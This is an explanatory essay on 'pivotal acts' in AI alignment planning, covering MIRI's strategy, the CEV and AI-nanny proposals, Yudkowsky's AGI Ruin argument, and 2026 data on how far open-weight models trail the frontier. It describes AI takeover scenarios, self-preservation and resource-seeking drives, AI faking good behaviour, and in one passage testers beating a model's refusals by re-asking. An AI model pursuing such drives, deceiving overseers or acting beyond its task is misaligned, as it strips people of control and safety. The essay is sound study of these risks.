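# Pivotal Acts in AI Alignment Planning, and the Problem of Keeping a Powerful System to One Narrow Task

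## Why early alignment researchers planned around one decisive step

A pivotal act is a single large step that people take with the help of a powerful AI to prevent anyone from later building an AI that destroys humanity. The idea took hold in the mid-2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It replaced a far more ambitious plan there, in which the first superhuman AI would work out what humanity really wants and then act on it. The change rested on a few concepts that researchers at the time took for granted.

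### Goals, scores and side effects

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, whereas an AGI could keep a company's accounts one month and learn shipping law the next. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A household robot told to clear the table is misaligned if it throws out the unopened post along with the crumbs, even though it followed the instruction.

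Alignment researchers of this period usually wrote an AI's goal as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used an example from the Disney film *Fantasia* in a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The broom's utility function U is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Mickey's own function would need many more entries, of which Soares listed a few: minus 10 if the workshop floods, plus 0.2 if the scene is funny, minus 1,000,000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more". The broom may wreck anything Mickey cares about that the broom's function leaves out.

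An agent with a utility function also needs a way of handling risk, because actions have uncertain results. For each action *a*, an expected-utility maximiser multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then picks the action with the highest total, written E[U | *a*]. A traveller who scores catching the train as 1 and missing it as 0 will prefer a road with a 95% chance of arriving in time to one with a 90% chance.

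This is harmless for the traveller, who cares about other things too, but the broom's only goal is a full cauldron. Suppose it puts the chance that the cauldron is full at 99.9 per cent. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so another pail of water would raise the expected score slightly, and the broom fetches it. Capping the score at 1 doesn't give an expected-utility maximiser a stopping point, because the probability never quite reaches certainty.

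Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, gave the usual defence of describing a machine in terms of a utility function in another talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original cup, three pennies poorer. Yudkowsky argued that agents advanced enough to avoid such losses will behave as if they had a consistent utility function. The argument is only about behaviour, so it does not require the machine to store a utility value anywhere, and it leaves open which function the behaviour will match.

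The last of the basic ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. Soares illustrated it with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot going to the supermarket for milk will choose the safer of two roads, even though nobody gave it a fear of death, because it can't bring the milk home if it is wrecked. Almost any other errand would favour the same choice. Russell had also warned in an earlier piece, two years before Taylor et al. (2016), that people will probably misstate the goal, and that a sufficiently capable system will protect its own existence and gather resources to achieve the goal as stated. Taylor et al., MIRI's research agenda for machine-learning systems, built on both worries. Each makes the other worse, because a misstated goal is a minor problem when people can switch the system off, but a more serious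 one when staying on helps the system achieve that goal.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted powerful AIs into types, and three of his names stuck. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue goals that may lie far in the future. These definitions cover more ordinary systems than the names suggest. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, classifies a calculator as a narrow oracle and an AI that did an ordinary office job without supervision as a sovereign.

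Bostrom thought it was not obvious that the danger rises steadily from oracle to sovereign. Each type can more or less do the work of the others, so they could ultimately achieve nearly the same things and differ mainly in how people try to control them. A genie obeys whoever commands it, so its safety depends on that person. It might describe its plan before acting, but according to the reading-group notes, it would have to compress a large and complicated future into a short conversation. If it has the wrong idea of what its owner values, it cannot know which details the owner would object to. Yudkowsky had earlier objected that an oracle needs goals too, because a machine that answers very hard questions must still decide what to learn and how to think.

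### A sovereign that acts on humanity's considered wishes

Yudkowsky's first plan was for a sovereign. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, with the stated aim of creating a self-improving "Friendly" AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) discusses what such an AI should do. In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and "extrapolating" to mean working that out.

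Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same treatment to all of humanity. It is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were more like the people we would like to be. The AI would act where these improved wishes agree. A strong and clear preference among 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60 per cent. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If human wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the early-stage AI was to call a programmer or shut itself down, and never guess.

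Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on an online encyclopedia that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing, illustrates the appeal of this scheme with a thought experiment. If the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their values, they might have told it to maximise glorious deaths in battle. Any generation that writes its morals into a machine takes a similar risk. CEV was meant to let people who disagree about values agree on a procedure, much as two physicists who disagree about the electron's mass can agree to measure it.

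But the 2004 essay contains no method for doing the extrapolation. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI does "something complicated" at that step, and he knew this left a gap. He thought choosing a good goal was easier than getting an AI to hold any goal without wiping out the species, and he compared arguments over the goal to planning the "Victory Party After The Revolution". For instance, an AI that learned to make people smile might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

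### Goertzel's AI nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own AGI project, thought the Friendly AI plan was far beyond any foreseeable science. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed first building a less intelligent system, an AI nanny. The nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance networks, control a large number of robots, and stop the development of any technology that threatened its work. It would have a strong built-in inhibition against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary. People would use that time to decide what kind of future they wanted.

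Goertzel rested the case on five premises. Nobody can practicably halt technological progress; progress lets smaller and less skilled groups do greater harm; people will grow less and less able to keep watch over it; a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that reliably brings about a good future; and a permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable. (His journal article of the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a nanny that holds superintelligence off for ever.)

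The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is also the hardest to believe. The reference entry *Nanny AI* records Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's reply that a safe nanny would require solutions to most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel's answers to his critics do not really address this objection. He conceded that nobody could specify the nanny's goals precisely, and proposed giving it the further goal of staying open-minded about whether it had misinterpreted the others, but then conceded that it might misinterpret that goal too. He also held that the argument for instrumental convergence, which he knew from the researcher Steve Omohundro, applied only to AIs competing with rivals of similar strength, but Russell's milk-fetching robot takes the safer road even though it has no rivals.

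The nanny was also meant to do much more than its name suggests. Besides guarding against dangerous technology, it was supposed to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods. In Bostrom's terms it is a sovereign, though one meant to give up its role at a set time. It resembles later plans in putting safety first and leaving the large decisions about the future until afterwards.

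### MIRI's change of plan

MIRI still held its older ambition in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), which records a discussion with the large charitable funder, Yudkowsky summarized the mission as "just go do it". MIRI's goal changed over the next few years.

The Arbital account gives several reasons why CEV had come to look like a bad first project. It sends an AI on an open-ended mission without supervision. It is recursive, since the extrapolated wishes may include wishes about how to extrapolate. Even the meaning of a phrase such as "know more" depends on human judgement, so the designers would first need an AI that could learn what people mean by their instructions, and then run CEV on top of that. They seemed unlikely to get all of this right on the first attempt at a smarter-than-human machine. If AGI was 20 years away or less, it was wiser to have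 a limited AI perform "some relatively simple pivotal act" and try CEV next.

The limited AI in question is task-directed, the kind of system Bostrom calls a genie. It carries out human orders, each of which it can finish with a bounded amount of effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* offered the hope that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

The condition about 20 years was becoming more pressing. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) reported that senior staff had shortened their AGI forecasts. One reason was AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players with fewer new ideas than many had thought necessary. The staff disagreed among themselves, but on average they thought AGI moderately more likely to arrive before 2035, then 18 years away, than they had a year or two earlier. Their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high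 probability that it would not arrive by then. The update also promised a write-up on task-directed AGI and on ways to limit the scope of what an AI works on.

In a December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) set out the whole strategy by reasoning backwards from a good long-run future, asking at each stage what would most likely have come just before. MIRI argued that people who rush to lock in the best possible future are likely to get it catastrophically wrong, so a good outcome needs a stable period in which to learn and deliberate. That period cannot begin while any AGI project might cause a catastrophe, so something must first end what MIRI called the acute risk period. Ending it requires some new technology, and the most likely way to get that technology soon enough is for task-directed AGI to automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks". MIRI concluded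 that developers should build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the capabilities needed for those tasks, because each extra capability makes alignment harder.

Some readers misread the word "minimal" as permission to do the least possible safety work. MIRI added a note clarifying that it meant minimal capabilities, with as much safety work as the developers could manage.

The project that built this system would need tight security, trustworthy leadership, a commitment to the common good and enough of a lead over its competitors to spend substantial time on safety. Its developers would need to understand what each part of the system was computing and why. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. It was describing what it considered the most likely route to a good outcome, not predicting success, and it thought other routes deserved some of the world's effort. MIRI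 planned to contribute early research into kinds of AI that people could understand and align. This work went badly, and MIRI later reported in a strategy update that it had lost hope in the research programme it began in 2017 and was looking for new plans.

### The two difficulties the plan creates

Leaving the long-term questions to a later generation makes the first AI's job smaller, but the plan still needs a large enough step. An AI that cured cancer would save millions of lives but leave every other AGI project as dangerous as before. The step has to change what everyone else is able to do, including people who have never heard of the plan or oppose it.

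Developers must also build a system that takes this step and does nothing else. In his 2017 MIRI talk, Soares said that even with a computer of any size, he could not make a smarter-than-human AI that put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. One reason is that a modest order becomes open-ended when a machine maximises the probability of having carried it out, as with the broom told to fill a cauldron in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Another is that a large system may contain or build processes with different goals. MIRI's strategy statement that December listed "subagent avoidance" among its lines of research, arguing that an AGI is likely to construct subprocesses that pursue many different goals. Soares warned that if even a subprocess for managing memory goes about its job as the broom did, the safety of the system's top-level goal may not matter.

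## What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Pivotal act*, first written in 2015, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". A plan built around one large step needs a test like this to tell whether the step is large enough.

The billion-year criterion excludes most of what people call important. Yudkowsky expected superintelligent AI, once built, to settle the long-run future for good or ill. On that view, an action matters on that timescale only if it changes whether a superintelligence arrives or what kind it is. Nobody can check a result a billion years out, so in practice readers rely on a second wording from the same page, which defines a pivotal act as a good event that upsets the gameboard, either by decisively settling a win or by drastically raising the probability of one.

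### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people would be tempted to stretch it and should resist. Backers of a project may want the term to cover it even after someone shows that it matters less than they thought, and they can nearly always find some roundabout way in which it is still relevant.

Yudkowsky gave the example of a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and offers grants for "AI safety". An applicant could work on making something smarter than people safe, but might get nowhere. A paper on robotic vehicles and unemployed truckers is much more likely to succeed. To justify it, the applicant argues that unemployment slows economic growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link may well hold, but each factor is only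 one of many influences on the next, so very little of the effect reaches the end of the chain. Yudkowsky thought many strained arguments of this kind contain a step where the project becomes "an input into a large pool of goodness" that has many other inputs.

He warned that if such arguments succeed, the money goes to research that universities would have done anyway. He conceded that nobody would need the category if they could put solid numbers on how much each project adds to the chance of a good outcome, but he thought such numbers unlikely. The guarded term is therefore a rough substitute for that calculation, and it excludes modest projects with a real effect as well as the paper on truckers.

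The term originally covered disasters too. An AI that turned the galaxies into paperclips counted as a pivotal event, because it would certainly make a difference a billion years later. This made questions such as "How difficult is the easiest pivotal act?" ambiguous, because destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. In November 2021 another researcher edited the page with Yudkowsky's agreement. Since then, "pivotal act" has meant only good events, "existential catastrophe" has meant the bad ones, and "astronomically significant event" has covered both.

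The edit also shortened the working definition by removing a clause about events that change "the future conditions under which a win or loss is determined". That clause described one of Yudkowsky's examples, the uploaded researchers, better than anything in the new summary does.

### The proof machine and the fifty researchers

A perfectly safe AI is easy to build if it doesn't have to do anything pivotal. Yudkowsky's examples were Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. He thought the central question about limited AI was which pivotal act would let developers build a system much more safely by restricting it to that act.

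Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is an unfinished dialogue about a design that fails this test. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions. Bob keeps finding ways it could still do harm, and Alice keeps adding restrictions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, then inside three layers of simulation, then limits its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that even a few bits of advice about policy could steer the world towards a hostile AI. In Alice's last version, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI outputs a proof of it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A simple verifier checks the proof, reports 1 or 0, and is then destroyed with thermite, so people learn only that the theorem is provable.

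Bob agrees that this might be safe, but he can't see what it is good for. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks "how is that going to save the world, exactly?" He says the machine would have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades but MIRI's own field by perhaps a week or a month, because most of MIRI's work was thinking up theorems and very little was proving them. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems, which would make it useful but would also give it a way to slip a dangerous idea into the design of later systems.

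The machine may be less useless than Bob thought. A reader commented below the dialogue that it amounts to a good solver for satisfiability problems, which ask whether any combination of settings meets a list of conditions. If the machine always tries its best, people can ask whether a solution exists that starts with 1, then whether one exists that starts with 0, and so on until they have the whole solution. They could search this way for anything they can specify exactly, though each answer gives the AI more influence over the result. Yudkowsky allowed that the machine might have some spectacularly clever use, and wrote that MIRI would make it a high research priority if anyone found one.

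The example that passes the test begins with a genie in Bostrom's sense. It can build molecular machines, but its designers have barred it from modelling human minds in much detail. Its operators order a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible. They then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster, which gives each researcher about 27 years of thinking time per day.

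The uploaded researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that they might fail. He counted the uploading as pivotal anyway because it would give them time to check their work while other AI projects barely advanced. They would also be the only uploads in the world, whereas a result from the proof machine would be one of many mathematical results.

### The deck of cards

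Yudkowsky's third test is a response to people who say that companies will build voice assistants because customers want them. He compared AI research to dealing from a deck with many ordinary cards and a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a bad one. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card ends the game. Voice assistants, chess programs and trading systems are ordinary cards, and dealing one doesn't prevent an ace from coming later.

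If a well-shuffled deck holds *r* red aces and *b* black ones, the first ace to appear is red with probability *r*/(*r* + *b*), however many other cards there are. With one red ace and nine black ones, the chance is 10 per cent. Adding a hundred ordinary cards or dealing 1 per cent more slowly delays the first ace but leaves the chance at 10 per cent. Changing the mix to nine red aces and one black raises it to 90 per cent. Yudkowsky called a card that makes such a change pivotal, and said it was a metaphor for what the uploaded researchers might achieve. A joker that permanently kept every ace out of play would be astronomically significant, but not necessarily good.

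A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal". This classification is the hardest to accept, because on Yudkowsky's own view of the stakes one percentage point is worth more than almost anything else a person could do, and eighty such gains would equal the whole move from 10 to 90. He gave no cut-off between one point and eighty, so readers have to judge the cases in between. The example also depends on small gains seldom adding up to a large one, an assumption some critics of the term reject.

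Yudkowsky also sorted a number of possible events:

| Event | Classification |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are far smarter than anyone unenhanced | Potentially pivotal |
| A limited AI that uploads people and runs them at speeds closer to an AI's | Potentially pivotal |
| A limited AI that prevents every hostile superintelligence, perhaps only for a time | Potentially pivotal |
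| A limited AI whose nanotechnology leads directly to one of the results above | Potentially pivotal |
| A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies | Borderline |
| Widely used gene therapy that brings anyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120 | Borderline |
| Curing cancer | Not pivotal |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Not pivotal |
| A very expensive treatment that adds 5 IQ points but works unreliably on very smart people | Not pivotal |
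| Making a billion dollars on the stock market | Not pivotal |
| Robotic cars that make professional drivers' skills less valuable | Not pivotal |

Intelligence enhancement appears in all three classes, at three different strengths, so an act's class depends on the size of its effect rather than the kind of technology. Yudkowsky gave no reason for calling the world government borderline. One likely reason is that monitoring helps only while it catches everyone, and that it does not bring anyone closer to building a safe AI.

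### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

One event on the list, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has since happened. The hypothesis is a conjecture, more than 150 years old, about how regularly the prime numbers occur. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. That is probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

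Lean's users and the contributors to Mathlib, its shared mathematics library, certified the proof within a day. Their paper, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes how. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib. Several checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false one. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not affect them. The episode resembled Alice's machine in that nobody had to trust the AI that wrote the proof, but here mathematicians kept the proof and can learn from it.

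Yudkowsky's classification holds on the grounds he gave. The proof did not solve the alignment problem, and every AGI project could continue as before.

Yudkowsky was still alarmed. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expected the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons need 90 per cent, but the same process line might be able to enrich it further. A week earlier, forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035.

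This reaction fits the old list better than it might seem, because the list sorts events by their effects, and a canary is useful for the information it provides. In the card game, the proof is an ordinary card that strongly hinted to the players that an ace was near.

The ability behind the proof is harder to classify. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026), Josh Snider agreed that powerful AI is probably close but argued that the news should not make people more pessimistic. AI had become superhuman at research before it gained broad autonomy, and Claude had worked on the problem for weeks without supervision or any reported misbehaviour. Snider hoped that such a system could do the same for alignment research. If so, it would resemble the fifty uploads by doing decades of work in a short time. It would also address part of Bob's complaint about the proof machine, since by Alpöge's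 account Claude supplied central ideas as well as carrying out the steps.

A commenter replied to Snider that everything depends on how hard alignment is. The commenter said it would be excellent news if alignment were about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, but suspected that it is far harder and that alignment able to hold a superintelligence may not exist.

The comparison with the uploads has two further weaknesses. Lean would have rejected a false proof whatever Claude's motives were, but alignment research has no such checker for a proposed AI design. The uploads also mattered because nobody else had any, whereas more than one company has AI that can do research mathematics. Six weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem, as Häggström (2026) recounts in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. If every laboratory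 can speed up its work on more powerful AI along with its work on safety, the deck is dealt faster and the proportion of red aces need not change. An AI that helped safety research far more than work on more powerful AI, or that only careful people could use, would have a much better claim to be pivotal.

### Three meanings in circulation

Raymond Arnold (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, recalled first hearing people discuss the term in 2020, five years after Yudkowsky defined it. It spread quickly when MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, and Arnold thought most people picked up the meaning from context rather than from Yudkowsky's definition. He complained in particular that people had stretched the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

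A delay can still qualify if someone has a way to use the time. A commenter under Arnold's post gave the example of a six-year delay, which is enough if a second plan will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Without a second plan, the delay would have to last as long as the work takes. By this reasoning, destroying the world's chip factories is a poor candidate, because others would rebuild them and the same race would resume. A ten-year setback looks more valuable to someone who expects AGI within a year or two and thinks the extra time would be enough to solve alignment. People who agree on the definition can therefore disagree about an act because their forecasts differ.

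In a second, much narrower sense, a pivotal act is a plan for a team with an aligned AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, "even if nonviolently". The AI researcher Andrew Critch, who opposed the idea, described it this way in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), and many people now mean this when they argue about pivotal acts. This meaning excludes the uploaded researchers, who would not need to shut anyone down. It also includes some acts that Yudkowsky's definition excludes, such as a shutdown that collapses after a year and leaves competitors in the same position as before.

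The third meaning is the broadest and does not mention AI. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch described a pivotal act as "a single, large world-changing act" sufficient to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. People who use the term more loosely often drop the requirement that the act be sufficient, so any drastic measure may count, from a treaty to an act of sabotage.

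Yudkowsky's definition doesn't require AI either, as the entry on intelligence enhancement shows. Johannes Mayer (2023) made this point in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, in response to readers who took the term to mean releasing an AGI to conquer the world. A global institution that could actually keep anyone from building a misaligned AGI would count. So would eating ten bananas in a minute, if that somehow had the same effect. Mayer's more serious example was an article so clear and widely read that nobody who read it could build a misaligned AGI by accident. It would have to reach everyone who might otherwise make that mistake, now and in the future, and it would not stop someone from building such a system on purpose.

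Mayer still thought that preventing every misaligned AGI would take a great deal of control over the world, whether that control belongs to a regulator or comes from knowledge that many people share. Mayer also set a higher bar than the Arbital page does, asking for a plan that saves humanity with very high probability, which uploading researchers might not meet.

One commenter disliked the word "act" because it suggests that a single action must remove the risk. Mayer replied that anyone can define ω as the sequence of actions X, Y and Z and treat it as one act. This is logically correct, and uploading a person would take many steps over a long time. But a sequence that one team can carry out by itself still differs from one that needs several governments to act in turn, because the second can fail if any government refuses.

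## The argument that a pivotal act is needed

A definition of a pivotal act doesn't show that anyone has to attempt one. Yudkowsky argued that someone must in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Points 3 to 7 of the list amount to an argument with six premises:

1. A misaligned AGI of sufficient ability would kill everyone.
2. People therefore cannot repeat the first attempt to run a system that dangerous. If it goes wrong, nobody is left to try again.
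3. Once the leading developer can build such a system, others will be able to within months or a few years.
4. Leading developers who hold back only postpone the danger.
5. A weak, safe system does nothing to stop someone else from building a dangerous one.
6. No action is both weak enough to be safe whatever the AI wants and strong enough to stop everyone else.

Yudkowsky concluded that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to prevent others from destroying the world. The AGI they use will be able to kill everyone, and its designers will have to make sure that it doesn't. He would accept a powerful AGI that could carry out the task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

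### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". Developers train and run most large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), so without them nobody could build a rival AGI for some time. Yudkowsky wrote that he does not advocate burning all GPUs and doesn't think anyone should use a powerful AGI to do it. Tiny machines would have to hunt down every GPU in a complicated open environment, which would make the AGI needlessly hard to align.

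He chose burning all GPUs as his example partly because he could deny proposing it. Every pivotal act he knew of lay outside the Overton window, the range of proposals that can get a public hearing. If someone asks how he dares to propose burning all GPUs, he can answer that the example is only "a mild overestimate" of the power the real act would take. If it were not an overestimate, burning all GPUs would be the least demanding act that works, and he would have to recommend it.

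Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment research, asking how a proposed method would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding proposals fail immediately, because either the system they describe is too weak for the job or the method gives no good reason to trust a system strong enough to do it.

If "mild" is wrong and the easiest sufficient act needs only a small fraction of the power in Yudkowsky's example, a team might manage it with a much safer system. Yudkowsky does not name the easier acts he has in mind, so readers cannot check how much less power they need. His example also measures a particular kind of power, the ability to physically interfere with other people's property. Uploading fifty researchers, the example from his earlier article, would take extraordinary engineering but would not require entering anyone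 else's data centre.

### One attempt, and what people can learn before it

To show how a misaligned AGI could win, Yudkowsky describes one that gets online, orders custom proteins and pays an unsuspecting person to mix them. Mixing them produces the first in a series of ever smaller and more capable machines. He calls this scenario a lower bound on what such a system could do.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. But he rejected the idea that one extraordinary system would surprise an otherwise unchanged world. He argued that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which weeds out systems that hide their abilities. So before any AI can build molecular machines,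 earlier systems will have done things almost as impressive, and will either have killed people by more ordinary means or have transformed human research.

The argument for a pivotal act can still hold under this different picture. It requires a failure that people cannot reverse, and a permanent loss of control would be such a failure even if nobody died.

Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky often conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second. A student pilot has to land the plane on the first solo flight, but by then has landed many times in a simulator and with an instructor. *AGI Ruin* grants that developers can gather plenty of information from weaker systems, so the dispute is over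 how closely those systems resemble the dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to show up only in systems that are already dangerous. Christiano replied that researchers can study in advance even an AI that fakes good behaviour.

People still disagreed in 2026 about whether a pivotal act was needed. Some argued that a method that works on an early model doesn't have to work on a far later one, because it only has to carry over from each model to the next. Others replied that small steps don't help if a model becomes able to act against its developers before they have updated their defences.

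The lack of a second attempt is also why Yudkowsky's argument moves from aligning one's own AI to stopping other people's. Every developer who reaches the dangerous level makes a first attempt. If the leader and five others each have an independent 90 per cent chance of getting it right, the chance that all six succeed is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. With twenty developers, it falls to 12 per cent. Real developers copy one another's methods, so their failures would tend to coincide, and the total risk would grow more slowly. The calculation also assumes that the AIs that turn out well do nothing to contain the ones that turn out badly.

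### How quickly others catch up

Yudkowsky guessed that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. Elsewhere in the list he mentions gaps of six months and three years. Nobody has yet built an AI that can destroy the world, but researchers can measure how far followers trail the leader on existing abilities. The easiest followers to measure are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

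*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of each major open-weight model and the release of the first public proprietary model that scored as well. The strongest open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3 because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days between. Several other flagships were also behind at launch: Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, by 175.

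Other measurements give longer lags. The research institute Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models further behind on tests with secret questions than on tests with public ones. There are two estimates for hacking ability, which is closer to what Yudkowsky fears. One is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other, from October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

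| What the test measures | How far open-weight models trail | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open model on December 3, 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best US open model on December 3, 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
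| Benchmarks with secret questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Every figure is under a year, so followers are now catching up at least as fast as Yudkowsky assumed. AISI also found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, was narrowing.

The shortest figures probably make the followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Results also vary with the test. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on one widely used index at its launch. But it ranked thirteenth on a leaderboard built from more than 17,500 real working sessions, according to Wen Zhou (2026), writing for the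 Chinese technology site IT Home.

A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026.

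If a follower trails by *L* months and horizons double every *D* months, the leader's horizon is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. If *D* is 3.6, a three-month lag makes it 1.8 times as long and a nine-month lag makes it 5.7 times as long. Lags this short support Yudkowsky's argument, because others would cross any danger threshold soon after the leader, leaving little time to act. But the leader would still be well ahead at any given moment, and an aligned leader could use that advantage for defence, which weakens the argument.

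ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The calculation above uses only the doubling time, which is the more robust of the two. Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares estimates derived from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If Naam is right, dangerous systems are further off than the chart suggests, but followers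 could be just as close behind.

The lags could also lengthen. Followers today can buy access to the leading models and study how they behave. A developer that thought it had a decisive system might keep it private and use it only for its own research.

### Whether restraint can do more than delay

Yudkowsky argues that restraint only delays the danger, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Over time, weaker actors can build a given system with a smaller share of the world's computing power. He allows one exception, a complete halt to hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. In an earlier discussion, he granted that some leaders of DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he was gloomy about what would happen once the technology spread beyond them.

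The record of open-weight models partly supports his argument. AISI points out that developers cannot withdraw a model's weights once they release them. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The model was also much cheaper to run than Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier and performed about as well on those tests. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

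But not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Wen Zhou puts its files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, which is far too much for a single consumer graphics card. For now, only companies and states with large data centres could train something like it. Governments can find and regulate them much more easily than hobbyists, though this advantage shrinks as the hardware gets cheaper.

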